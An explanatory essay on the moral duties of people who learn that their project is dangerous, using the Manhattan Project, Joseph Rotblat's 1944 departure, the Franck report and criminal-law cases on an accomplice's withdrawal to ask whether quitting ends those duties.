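# Duties that come from knowing a project's dangers, and whether abandoning the project ends them

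## What knowing of a danger adds to one's duties

People who work on a dangerous project often learn of the danger before anyone else, including those it could harm. For example, a chemist reads the first toxicity results, or an engineer notices that a calculation is wrong. Philosophers, lawyers and professional bodies have tried to work out what a person in that position owes to others. Physicists faced this question over the atomic bomb in the 1940s, chemists and biologists have faced it since, and AI researchers face it now.

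Many people who learn that their project is dangerous respond by stopping. Someone resigns, or an organisation cancels the work or withdraws the product. *Abandonment* here means ending one's part in a project in any such way, and a *pause* is a stop that people intend to end, at a set date or once some condition holds. The *hazard* is any feature of the project or its product that could cause serious harm, whether or not it has hurt anyone yet. Abandonment sometimes fulfils all of a person's duties, but it can also fulfil very few of them, because the hazard remains after the person who understood it best has left.

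### Ignorance as an excuse

Philosophers usually hold a person responsible for an act only if the person had enough control over it and knew enough about it, as Rudy-Hiller explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2022). In his example, John presses a button that starts a treadmill with Mary on it. On a first account, John deserves blame only if he knew that the button would start the treadmill or make Mary fall, and also knew that this mattered morally. If he thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse.

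An engineer who builds on rock that every surveyor judged sound has probably done nothing blameworthy if the rock gives way. Once she reads a new survey that shows a fault, she can't plead ignorance for anything she does from then on. She can also now warn the town, which she couldn't do before she knew about the fault.

Ignorance of a hazard does not excuse people who ought to have found out about it. This is called *culpable ignorance*.

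Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two rival views of when people are culpable for not having found something out. Volitionists think people are culpable for their ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. Attributionists think people are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. If an engineer never ordered a survey, a volitionist would blame her for her ignorance only if she had realised at some point that she should order one. An attributionist would blame her if she skipped it because she didn't much care who lived in the valley.

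The volitionist has to find an earlier moment at which she knew what she was neglecting, and carry the blame forward from there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes this move under the name of "tracing". Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, objects that the volitionist version works with too narrow an idea of control, and he looks to the person's capacities instead. His objection matters for hazardous projects. If blame always has to go back to a conscious lapse, people who never let the question cross their minds will mostly escape it. (A related worry, which the history of 3M brings out, is that duties tied to knowledge reward people for not looking.)

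People tend to learn of a hazard gradually, so the first duty that comes with a suspicion is usually to find out more. Someone who has seen two odd readings has no proof yet, but she knows enough to see that she should check. If she decides not to, even a volitionist can call her later ignorance culpable.

### Four grounds of duty

Losing an excuse exposes a person to blame, but her duties depend on why the hazard is her concern. There are at least four possible reasons.

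She may have helped to create the danger. A *duty from contribution* is a duty to prevent or repair harm that one has helped to make possible. It requires her to stop adding to the danger and, if the danger is already out in the world, to warn people and help put it right. She can have this duty even if she did nothing wrong. Someone whose careful work unexpectedly turns out to be dangerous still has more reason than a passer-by to deal with it. How much she has to repair presumably depends on how large her part was and what she could have foreseen.

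She may also have a *duty from capacity*, which is a duty to prevent harm because one can, whoever caused the danger. Leys, a philosopher, gave an example in *Physics Today* in March 1952. A mechanic doesn't normally have to ask where a motorist is going, but if he finds sawed-off shotguns in a car he is repairing, he will wonder whether he ought to call the police. He didn't supply the guns, and Leys points out that in making the call he stops acting as a mechanic. If he ought to call, it is because he has seen the guns and can reach a telephone. This kind of duty mostly requires a warning. It weakens as it demands more sacrifice from the person, or as better-placed people take over the problem. Finishing the repair would be a different matter, because the mechanic would then be helping to put the gang back on the road.

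Someone who knows of a danger may have a *role duty* to act on it, which is a duty that comes with a position such as engineer, manufacturer or safety researcher. An inspector, for example, has to inspect and report what she finds. She may also have to stop the work by refusing to sign it off, and she may have to keep watch over it for years, which is much more than a bystander has to do.

Or she may have given her word. If she tells her colleagues to leave the cracks to her, they will stop looking at them. A duty from undertaking comes from a promise, or from taking on a task in a way that leads other people to rely on it. She then has to keep watch until her colleagues release her or someone else takes over, understanding what the task involves.

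One person can have all four duties at once, and resigning affects them differently. It can end a role duty. An inspector who resigns on Friday leaves Monday's inspection to her successor, though she isn't excused for anything she should have reported on Thursday. If she also designed the spillway, resigning doesn't change the fact that it exists partly because of her. She keeps what she knows but loses access to the instruments, the files and the people who would have listened to her, so her capacity to help is reduced but not gone. Her promises to the people downstream still bind her, though a promise she made to her employer as part of the job may well end with it.

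### Heather Douglas on recklessness and negligence

Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, argues that being a scientist does not exempt anyone from these duties. Scientists have sometimes claimed to be exempt from many of these duties, arguing that their job is to produce knowledge and that what others do with it is not their concern.

She starts from the responsibility everyone has for what they intend and for some side effects of what they do. Following the philosopher Joel Feinberg, she calls people reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one unknowingly but through some fault. Suppose someone sets fire to a field in a dry summer to clear the brush, and the fire spreads to the neighbours. He was negligent if he never thought about how to control the fire, and reckless if he saw the risk and lit it anyway. By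 these definitions, someone who learns of a hazard halfway through a project was at worst negligent until then, but becomes reckless by carrying on if the risk is unreasonable.

Heather Douglas argues that being a scientist does not cancel the ordinary duty. Some roles do reduce what a person owes. A defence lawyer who learns of a client's past crimes need not report them, though other people should. But that exception holds only because the adversarial system gives the job of uncovering crime to somebody else, and science has no similar arrangement. Nor do people value knowledge above everything else, since nobody would hand over their children for chemical testing, however much it might teach us.

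Her other argument is that scientists are in a position to notice dangers that outsiders would miss. Before the first atomic test, some of the physicists worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end human life. Hans Bethe worked on the problem and concluded that it couldn't happen. No outsider would have known to ask. Scientists could hand the duty to watch for such dangers to others only if society had overseers who followed every project at every stage and had the authority to change it, and scientists would then lose much of the independence they prize.

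Heather Douglas argues that scientists' duty to think about consequences continues after they have planned a study and chosen its methods, because studies rarely go to plan and an unexpected result calls for as much judgement as an expected one. This is probably the most useful part of her argument for people who discover a hazard midway through a project, which is when hazards are usually discovered.

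The argument is strong because it holds scientists only to the ordinary duty of care that a driver has on the road, although she adds that scientists can do far more harm than a driver and usually work on unfamiliar ground. It is less helpful for deciding which risks are unreasonable. She leaves that judgment to the people involved, while saying that the vast majority of research should continue and that outright prohibition is very hard to justify. The argument also offers less guidance once scientists abandon a project, because they have stopped creating new risk. If the hazard remains, recklessness and negligence don't tell us much about what they still owe, unless we count leaving without a word as careless in itself. Their remaining duties would have to rest mainly on their contribution to the hazard and their capacity to reduce it.

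### Bridgman's refusal

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, is her main opponent. At a public meeting in October 1945 he said that responsibility for the bomb fell on the government and people who had called for it, "not upon the scientist", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Prof. Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945). *Time* magazine quoted a blunter version in 1948: "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there." In an essay published in 1947 he held that trying to understand nature takes everything people have, so they can accept no handicaps, and he called limits on the tools or subjects of science unthinkable.

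Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, defends Bridgman against Heather Douglas and distinguishes several claims he might have been making. One is that knowledge outranks every other value, which Jalloh agrees is untenable. Another is that moral duties would burden science so heavily that society would lose more than it gained. Douglas fairly replies that reflection may slow science down, as care slows a driver down, but everyone bears that burden when behaving responsibly. Jalloh prefers a reading on which only the values of science count for a scientist *as a scientist*. Moral and political values still bind the same person as a citizen, and he may choose to take on responsibility for his work, but Bridgman objected to having it imposed on him.

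This last version is harder to refute, but it gives Bridgman much less than he seemed to want. If the physicist owes a warning as a citizen, he still owes it, and he still knows outside the laboratory what he learned inside it. This version does protect the idea that moral demands are no part of what makes a piece of physics good physics, but one can accept that idea and still think the physicist should give the warning.

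A government that commissions a weapon is responsible for it, but that does not reduce the responsibility of the people who built it, since several parties can each be responsible for one outcome. Hardly any of the public had heard of the atomic bomb before August 1945, so it is difficult to see how "the people" had called for it.

Bridgman's conduct was more complicated than his slogans. Jalloh shows that he volunteered for the bomb project and measured how uranium compounds and plutonium behave under very high pressure, which contributed directly to the design of implosion bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. At the 1945 meeting he wanted the bomb put under international control and wanted countries to promise not to pursue such investigations without informing the rest of the world. That position is hard to reconcile with his later essay's view that limits on research were unthinkable.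 In 1946, before the nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll, he wrote to Bethe about the remote possibility that the ocean might explode, and he wanted scientists to do everything in their power to rule it out. His stated reason was that the public might otherwise turn on science and destroy its freedom, so self-interest led him to something very like a duty of care.

### Leaving misuse to others

A more modest position than Bridgman's is that somebody should worry about misuse, but not necessarily the scientist. Thomas Douglas (2014) gives the most careful discussion of this position in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*. The *dual-use problem* arises when someone is deciding whether to pursue a project that is likely to create or spread scientific knowledge, people could use that knowledge well or badly, and the risk of misuse is serious enough to make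 it unclear whether the project is permissible.

Such a person has to think about how others might use her work. She can carry out what he calls a use assessment, working out how people are likely to use the knowledge and deciding partly on that basis whether to go ahead. Or she can try to change the circumstances, for instance by developing a safeguard that blocks the bad uses but not the good ones. Scientific isolationism is the view that she need do neither, and may choose her projects without morally appraising how others will use the results.

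He starts by noting that most people think an arms manufacturer should consider what its customers will do with the weapons, and that a firm selling household chemicals should consider whether its buyers are making illicit drugs. Knowledge, he argues, is also a tool with good and bad uses, so anyone who wants to treat it differently needs an argument.

One argument against such duties appeals to uncertainty. Oppenheimer (1948), in *Physics in the Contemporary World*, maintained that no scientist can hope to evaluate what his research will finally produce for other people, beyond knowledge, and that his true responsibility is to the integrity and vigour of his science. Thomas Douglas replies that uncertain is not the same as unknowable. If there is a clear route from a discovery to a weapon, and known groups want such a weapon, misuse is more likely. Governments considering whether to sell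 arms to rebels in a civil war face at least as much uncertainty, and nobody tells them to stop considering the consequences. Douglas seems right. Oppenheimer's point does hold for much basic research, where nobody can yet see such a route, but a person who already knows of a specific hazard is not in that situation.

A better argument, and the one Thomas Douglas takes most seriously, appeals to a division of moral labour. Lawyers fight for their own clients and doctors for their own patients, while other institutions look after overall fairness. Similarly, expert agencies could assess the risks of misuse while scientists do their research within the rules. The agencies would know more about security than a virologist does, and they could avoid much duplicated effort by assessing a whole type of research at once.

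He finds two faults in this arrangement. First, it excuses scientists only if the agencies do their part, and in 2014 they mostly didn't. Research ethics committees looked at how scientists ran a study but generally ignored what others might do with the findings, and most funders didn't consider misuse either. Second, even in an ideal system it would be foolish to release scientists from all checking, because a quick look in the rare cases where the danger is clear and severe takes little effort and could prevent a great deal of harm. He tentatively concludes that scientists may leave misuse to others in most cases, but not in those that raise a dual-use problem, which are the only ones where they would want the excuse. He also addresses replaceability, the argument that someone else would do the work anyway, which matters a great deal in Google's withdrawal from a military contract.

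In his 1956 essay *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist*, Jacob Bronowski argued on democratic grounds for leaving the decision to others. He thought that people who tell scientists they should not have invented or disclosed something are asking them to take decisions that belong to the nation. He compared this to the behaviour of Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union on his own judgement. The argument has some force, since a scientist who secretly decides for everyone is worrying. But a scientist who declines to do a piece of work decides only about her own labour, and one who tells the government what she has found is helping the nation to decide. Bronowski himself approved of disclosing a matter of public importance to an elected leader. Both the democratic argument and the division of labour seem to require a warning, because agencies cannot assess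 a hazard, and electorates cannot vote on one, if the only people who know about it have kept quiet.

### How duties end

People who leave a dangerous project often say that it is no longer their responsibility. This could mean several things, which an everyday promise helps to distinguish. Suppose you promise to feed a neighbour's cat for a week.

If you feed the neighbour's cat for the week, you *discharge* the duty, which means you have done all that it required. If the neighbour comes home on Wednesday, the duty lapses, because there is nothing left for you to do even though you haven't fed the cat for a week. If you fall ill on Tuesday and can't get out of bed, you no longer have to feed the cat yourself, but a new duty replaces the original one, and you have to ring someone who can. If you just forget, you breach the duty, but it doesn't end. The cat still needs food, and you now also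 owe the neighbour an explanation and possibly payment for a vet's bill.

Resigning from a job normally ends the duties that came with it, but does not fulfill them. If an engineer should have reported a flaw in March and didn't, she breached her duty then, and resigning in April does not undo the breach.

### The engineer and the dam

Imagine an engineer at a firm designing a dam above a small town. While checking the foundations, she finds that the rock on one side will give way once the reservoir is full, and that the flood would kill people. She resigns the same week and tells nobody.

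In the simplest version, the dam exists only on paper and the project ends when she leaves. Her duty from contribution required her to stop helping to build a lethal dam, and she has discharged it by leaving. Her duty from capacity has lapsed because there is no longer a flood to prevent. She did breach her role duty, since the firm employed her to report what she found. A fairly small duty replaces it, which is to send the firm a note describing the flaw in case someone uses the drawings later. The townspeople have no complaint against her, since her leaving was enough to protect them.

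Now suppose the dam is already standing and the reservoir is full. Her resignation does not protect the people below, and it may make things worse, because she can no longer read the gauges. She seriously breached her role duty, which has now lapsed. If she helped to design the dam, her duty from contribution is as strong as it was before she left. She must warn the owner and, if the owner does nothing, whoever can order the water lowered, or the townspeople themselves. She must also help with the repair, at least by handing over her calculations and answering questions about them. If she had promised to monitor the wall, she must keep doing so as far as she can, or find someone who will.

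Suppose instead that she had no part in the design and joined the firm last month as an inspector. She then has no duty based on having contributed, which also removes most of her duty to repair. She still has a duty to warn, because she may be the only person who knows of the danger.

Sending a letter does not discharge the duty to warn if she has good reason to think the owner will ignore it. Her contract may forbid her to talk, but the defence lawyer's case suggests that confidentiality can reduce the duty when somebody else has the job of finding the flaw and is doing it, and here nobody is. If the dam breaks before she has told anyone, she can no longer warn the town, and heavier duties replace that one: to help the rescuers, tell the inquiry the truth, and make what amends she can.

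In the last version the dam is again only a plan when she resigns, but another builder takes over. She has met her duty not to build it herself. The flood is still coming, though, and preventing it is cheaper now than it will ever be again, since a redesign costs far less than an evacuation. She owes the new builder a warning before the concrete goes in. If the builder is using her drawings, she owes it as a contributor, and staying silent would bring her close to complicity, which is responsibility for other people's wrongdoing that comes from having helped or taken part in it. If the builder started from scratch, she owes the warning only because she knows about the danger.

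If the builder listens to her, understands the calculation and goes ahead anyway, most of the blame moves to the builder, who is now reckless in Feinberg's sense. But the people in the town haven't agreed to the risk, so she should take the matter to the authority that licenses dams. She no longer has a duty to warn if a competent authority has her evidence and is acting on it. If the authority doesn't act on the evidence either, what she owes is much harder to say. She would have to keep trying for a while, and longer if the drawings are hers, but reasonable people will disagree about how long and how much she must sacrifice.

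## Joseph Rotblat leaves the atomic bomb project, 1944

In December 1944 the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to the US Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat*, he was the only wartime scientist to leave Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, for moral reasons. His position was much like that of an engineer who resigns from a dangerous dam project while another builder continues it, except that Rotblat's colleagues already knew how dangerous their project was.

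### Why he joined and why he left

Rotblat realised in early 1939, while still in Warsaw, that a uranium bomb might be possible. His experiments had shown that a uranium atom releases spare neutrons when it splits, and these could split more atoms. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls trying to push the idea out of his mind because he didn't think scientists should make weapons of mass destruction. But he worried that German scientists might not have the same scruples. That August he asked his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, what to do. Rotblat told the historian Martin Sherwin, in *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, that Wertenstein said he wouldn't do such work himself but declined to advise him.

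Within weeks Germany had overrun Poland, and Rotblat decided to go ahead. He reasoned that if Hitler got a bomb, only the threat of retaliation would stop him from using it. Rotblat never thought the Allies should drop one, even on Germany. He worked on the problem in Liverpool under James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, and followed him to Los Alamos early in 1944.

Forty years later, in *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) explained publicly for the first time why he had left. *Rotblat Account*, a museum's long extract from that essay, describes a dinner in March 1944 at the Chadwicks' house, where he was lodging. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were dying every day fighting the Germans, and Rotblat felt this was a betrayal of an ally. The Danish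 physicist Niels Bohr, who came to Rotblat's room in the mornings to hear the BBC news, also told him he feared a nuclear arms race between East and West.

Rotblat could see how much effort the Americans were putting into the bomb, and he thought it less and less likely that Germany could build one during the war. He stayed because he couldn't rule out that the Germans had found a shortcut. Late in 1944 Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence reports, the Germans had given up, and Rotblat asked to leave.

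The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded by showing Chadwick a thick dossier in which agents claimed that Rotblat was a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat used the dates in it to prove that the agents had invented conversations. The chief admitted that the dossier was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

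Rotblat was recalling these events forty years later, and some of the details are doubtful. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, his biographer Brown (2025) calls the circumstances of his departure "far more complicated" than the "moralistic account" of 1985, though no less noble. Chadwick, for example, saw obvious advantages for British physics in having him back at Liverpool. Rotblat also wrote that a box holding all his documents vanished on the train to New York, yet many of his Los Alamos papers survive in an archive in Cambridge. Groves's remark is easier to believe, since Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the day he took charge of the project.

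By his own account, Rotblat left in 1944 because he had lost his reason for accepting the danger of a uranium bomb, which he had understood since 1939. In the terms that Heather Douglas takes from Feinberg, he thought the risk was reasonable while it might restrain Hitler, but not once Hitler had no bomb. This limits what we can learn from him about people who discover a danger midway through their work. Groves and Bohr told him about dangers he hadn't considered, but he kept working for months after the dinner with Groves and asked to leave only when he heard that Germany had no bomb.

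### The reasons others gave for staying

Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because they feared a German bomb. He couldn't discuss his decision with them after announcing it, but he gathered their reasons for staying from earlier conversations and much later ones.

The most common reason for staying was scientific curiosity. These physicists wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and thought they should join the debate about using the bomb only after the test. Wanting to know whether a weapon works doesn't justify building it, however understandable the curiosity. Waiting also left them only three weeks to object between the test on 16 July 1945 and the bombing of Hiroshima. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, writes that physicists had little doubt by 1944 that the bomb would work, so they could not easily defend waiting on the grounds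 that it might fail. Some people hardly made a decision. Richard Feynman, who was at Los Alamos as a young man, admitted shortly before his death that in the race against time he forgot to think about why he had joined.

Others believed that the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. This is the best of the reasons, because it could justify the work if it was true. The Allies planned to invade Japan on 1 November 1945 and expected huge losses. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would probably have surrendered before then without the bombs or an invasion, but historians still argue about this, and a physicist at Los Alamos could reasonably have believed the opposite. Even if the bomb would shorten the war, it did not follow that the Allies should drop it on a city without warning. Scientists who carried on in order to save lives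 therefore had good reason to care about how governments would use the bomb, but they put off doing anything about it until peace returned, when the bomb would already have been used.

Another group agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. A heavy sacrifice can limit a duty from capacity, but it is a much weaker excuse for helping to build something you think nobody should build. It is a better excuse for keeping quiet, since a junior physicist could have asked for other work without denouncing anyone. Rotblat was also wanted back at a laboratory in Liverpool, which presumably made leaving easier for him than for many of the others.

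Rotblat thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide how to use their work. Thomas Douglas's division of moral labour would excuse them only if those others were doing their part. Without telling Congress, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, formed the Interim Committee to advise on using the bomb. Its four scientific advisers were all leaders of the project, so a physicist who left the decision to others was leaving it partly to his own bosses.

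J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, gave an argument for continuing the work that Rotblat's list leaves out. *Thoughts on Making the Bomb* (Lamperti, 2012) describes meetings that the physicist Robert Wilson organised at Los Alamos to discuss what the bomb would mean for civilisation. Oppenheimer told those attending that the work should go on even after Germany's defeat, because people had to see how terrible the bomb was before they could find ways to control it. Wilson let himself be persuaded, although he often argued that a demonstration in an uninhabited area would serve the purpose. He seems to have been right that Oppenheimer's argument supports showing the world the bomb but doesn't require dropping it on a city.

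### Exit and voice

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways people respond when an organisation goes wrong. They can leave, which he called *exit*, or complain and press for change, which he called *voice*. A customer who switches brands uses exit, and a party member who argues against the leadership uses voice.

Leaving (exit) puts pressure on managers if they notice the losses and care about them, but it doesn't show them what is wrong. Complaining (voice) does, though it takes more effort and managers can ignore it. A credible threat to leave often makes a complaint more effective. But if the people who care most leave first, fewer critics remain inside. Hirschman also pointed out that nobody can fully exit from a public evil, a harm that reaches everyone. A physicist who leaves a bomb project still lives in a world with the bomb,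 so he has a reason to keep arguing from outside.

Rotblat told Chadwick his real reason for leaving, and Chadwick disagreed with him, but Rotblat couldn't tell his colleagues. It isn't clear how many of them heard about Groves's remark. He told Sherwin that he had mentioned it to one person at most, but in an interview with Stefania Maurizi, in *Il mio no all'atomica*, he said that he had told his colleagues and they hadn't believed him. He also told Maurizi that the news about Germany was confidential and that the other scientists didn't have it. By keeping quiet, he withheld from them both the news and the fact that a colleague thought it was a reason to stop.

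Wilson's later regret suggests that this silence mattered. Commemorating the first atomic test, he wrote that one might have expected at least one of the hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos to leave, and that he was sorry he hadn't left himself. He didn't know that Rotblat had. We can't tell whether Wilson would have followed him, but Wilson recalled that stopping "was not in the air", and Rotblat might have changed that by leaving openly.

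It is hard to blame Rotblat for agreeing to keep quiet in 1944. He had broken a security rule by meeting a friend in Santa Fe, which left him vulnerable even though Chadwick had approved the visits. If he had refused, the army might not have let him go. Criminal law usually requires an accomplice who withdraws to let the others know, and Rotblat would probably have failed that test. He had less excuse after the war, when the bomb was no longer a secret. He told Sherwin that for a long time he hadn't wanted to talk about it, and that he wrote the 1985 essay only because an editor pressed him.

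### The scientists who stayed and objected

Physicists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, another branch of the project, raised their concerns without leaving. They had solved most of their technical problems, so they had time to think about what would come after the war. In June 1945 a committee of seven under James Franck sent Stimson the Franck report. The committee wrote that its knowledge of the science, and its long preoccupation with what the bomb meant for the world, "imposes on us the obligation" to make suggestions. This is very close to saying that knowing of a danger creates a duty.

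Franck's committee asked the government not to attack Japan without warning, and to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place first. It wanted decisions about the bomb to serve the long-term aim of an international agreement to control nuclear weapons. It predicted that a surprise attack would weaken public support for the United States abroad, start an arms race and reduce the chances of that agreement.

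The advice came too late, as the Interim Committee had already agreed on 1 June, ten days before the report's date, to recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory and sat on the panel of scientific advisers, forwarded the report with a note suggesting that it needed little attention. Four days later the panel, which Oppenheimer chaired, told Stimson that it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Officials kept the Franck report secret for years.

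Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist on Franck's committee, then wrote a petition to President Truman, and about seventy scientists signed the final version in July 1945. They asked him not to use atomic bombs against Japan unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them, and even then to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. Groves's office held on to the petition, and it reached Stimson's office only around 1 August. Truman was away at the Potsdam conference and almost certainly never saw it. While Szilard was collecting signatures, Groves was looking for ways to take action against him (*Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*).

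Neither document asked the government to abandon the project, and the people who signed them kept contributing to it while warning the government what it was risking. There is little reason to think Rotblat could have stopped the bomb by speaking out. Bohr had taken his worries about an arms race to Roosevelt and Churchill in person in 1944, and they rejected his proposals. Szilard didn't expect to succeed either, but he wanted scientists to be "clearly and unmistakably on record" as opposing the bomb's use on moral grounds, and he did get their opposition on record.

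### What Rotblat's leaving achieved

Rotblat ended his own contribution by leaving, but he changed nothing in the project. At Los Alamos he had been measuring the gamma rays that accompany fission, and others could carry on without him. In March 1945 the undersecretary of war asked Groves whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves said he had heard no rumours of it, according to the record Byers quotes. Rotblat had left three months earlier, though the undersecretary may have been asking only about senior officials. Groves and the undersecretary agreed that Germany's defeat would end the race without removing "the necessity for going ahead".

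Rotblat had already made most of his contribution by the time he left. Finney (2007), in *Joseph Rotblat*, describes the measurements that he and two colleagues completed in Liverpool by mid-1941. Chadwick used them in a British report that was critical to starting a serious bomb programme. Rotblat told Sherwin that he felt more responsible than most of his colleagues because he had started the work in England. By leaving in December 1944, he met his duty to stop helping and avoided another eight months of work on a weapon he no longer thought he should build. But leaving did very little to meet the rest of the duty that came from his contribution.

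### His work after the war

Before he began campaigning, Rotblat went back to Liverpool to restart its cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles. Chadwick also wanted him to collate the nuclear data that British scientists were bringing home from the Manhattan Project. Brown writes that after Hiroshima, Rotblat resolved to campaign against nuclear weapons and to move into medical physics. Underwood (2009), in *Joseph Rotblat*, adds that Rotblat proposed a moratorium on research related to nuclear weapons. He also organised the Atom Train, a travelling exhibition that explained the good and bad sides of nuclear energy to the British public.

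In 1954 Rotblat explained the new hydrogen bomb to BBC viewers. A few months later a Japanese scientist told him what was in the radioactive dust that an American test had dropped on a fishing boat. Rotblat worked out from this that he had underestimated the bomb's power by orders of magnitude. He had kept quiet about the danger in 1944, but this time he told the public, writing a report that corrected his mistake despite official opposition.

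In 1957 he helped start the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss arms control. He was their secretary general until 1973 and later their president. British Pugwash (2005) says the organisation is widely credited with laying the technical foundations for several treaties, including the partial ban on nuclear tests. That is a friendly judgement from inside the movement, though Rotblat and Pugwash did share the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

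He seems to have done all this partly because he thought he still owed something. In 1985 he wrote that the Manhattan Project had changed how he carried out his "obligations to society", and that he and his old colleagues met at Pugwash out of concern about a threat that came partly from their work. That suggests a duty from contribution. He also mentioned that he knew about the hydrogen bomb from Los Alamos, which suggests a duty from capacity, since few people outside the project could have warned of it so early. He had other motives too. The bombings appalled him, and in 1945 he learned that his wife had not survived the war. People often campaign out of grief or conviction without feeling obliged to. But he described his later work as an obligation, which suggests he didn't believe that leaving had settled everything.

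By 1985 Rotblat had also given up the argument that had persuaded him to join. He wrote that deterrence wouldn't have worked on Hitler, who would probably have used his last order from the bunker to destroy London, whatever the retaliation (quoted in Miller 2005). Yet he ended the essay by admitting that he was not an absolute pacifist and that, in a similar situation, "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way". Pugwash History's *Rotblat* (2009) attributes this mostly to a scientist's care for exact language. That seems too generous, because Rotblat immediately added that people abandon their moral ideas once fighting starts. He evidently didn't trust anyone's scruples, including his own, to survive the start of another war, and he concluded that the main effort had to go into preventing nuclear war.

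## What criminal law asks of an accomplice who withdraws

Joseph Rotblat broke no law by leaving Los Alamos quietly, but a person who backs out of a crime can still be responsible for what the others go on to do. Criminal courts have often had to decide what a helper must do, besides leaving, to escape that responsibility. Their answers are a useful comparison for people who leave dangerous but legal projects.

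### The Model Penal Code rule

Many American states base parts of their criminal law on the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under the Code, a person is an accomplice if he wants to bring about a crime and helps, agrees to help or tries to help someone plan or commit it. He escapes liability only if he ends his part before the others commit the crime and also undoes all the effect of his help, warns the police in time, or makes some other proper effort to prevent the crime.

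What a helper must do to deprive his help of effect depends on the help he gave. In the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *The State of New Hampshire v. Paul Formella* (2008), one of the judges quotes the commentary by the Code's drafters on this point. Under that commentary, someone who has supplied weapons can't just announce that he is out; he must "get back the arms". Someone who only encouraged the others may do enough by telling them that he now disapproves, if they hear it in time to reconsider. Some helpers can't undo their help without stopping the crime, so they may go to the police instead.

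Illinois judges give juries the same three options, using the wording in Illinois Courts' *Responsibility For Act Of Another* (2016). Connecticut is stricter. *Section 53a-10* of the Connecticut General Statutes (2018) requires a helper to remove all the effect of his help and to show that he gave up his criminal purpose completely and voluntarily.

### A lookout who walked away

In June 2007 Paul Formella, a student at Hanover High School in New Hampshire, went back to the school with two friends to get books from their lockers on the second floor. They met another group of students who were about to steal mathematics exams from the third floor and who asked them to keep watch. Formella and his friends agreed to shout something like "did you get your math book?" up the stairs if anyone came.

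On the way to their lockers, Formella and his companions checked whether anybody was around. Once they had their books, they all felt this was wrong and went back down. Some janitors told them to leave the building, so they waited in the parking lot for five or ten minutes until the thieves came out with the exams. Everyone then shared the questions. The following week someone told the dean, Formella admitted his part to the police, and a judge convicted him as an accomplice.

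Formella argued on appeal that his help had lost its effect when he left, because he was no longer acting as a lookout. He also complained that the trial judge hadn't determined whether he left before or after the theft. The New Hampshire Supreme Court upheld the conviction and thought the timing made no difference, because he had done nothing to undo the help he had already given. He hadn't told the janitors or tried to talk the thieves out of it, and he hadn't told the thieves he was leaving, so they didn't know he had gone.

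His argument is better than it may sound, because a lookout is useful mostly for the warnings he has yet to give, and Formella could give none after he left. But he had also encouraged the thieves by agreeing to keep watch, and leaving didn't undo that. As Justice Dalianis pointed out in a separate opinion, for all they knew he was still keeping watch, so they could carry on without worrying that someone would catch them. If he had told them he was leaving, they might have reconsidered.

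The majority of the court held that a helper must show the others that he has withdrawn, early enough for them to withdraw too. He does not have to stop the crime. Shouting up the stairs that he was leaving would probably have been enough.

### Help that keeps working

Telling the others that one is quitting is not always enough. *Eldredge v. United States*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit in 1932, involved a defendant who, with three colleagues, began embezzling from a Utah bank in 1919 and falsifying its books to hide the losses. Eldredge left the bank in 1921 but kept helping with the cover-up, later from a job as a bookkeeper at a loan company. In March 1928 he told one of the others that he was "absolutely through". The others continued until October 1931, when the shortage of $108,200 was discovered.

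Prosecutors charged Eldredge with conspiracy more than three years after that conversation, and he argued that the time limit had passed. The court agreed that a member can leave a plan to steal more money by telling his associates that he will take no further part. But this plan also involved hiding the earlier theft, which would have been discovered at once unless somebody kept falsifying the books. Eldredge had done nothing to interrupt the concealment. With one judge dissenting, the court compared him to a man who says he is leaving a plot to dynamite a building when someone has already set the fuse. To withdraw, the court said, such a man "must step on the fuse".

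*The Defence of Withdrawal* (Brookbanks, 2016) describes two other cases that suggest how much the required effort varies. In New Zealand, a man named Pink told his companions on the way to a robbery that they were crazy and that it was a dumb idea, then stayed away from the scene. The court discharged him. In Canada, a woman accused of joining her husband's plan to kill their children said she had abandoned it that afternoon. The Supreme Court of Canada held that telling her husband so could not be enough, since she could have hidden the medication he used, taken the children away or called the authorities. The court required steps in proportion to a person's part in the plan.

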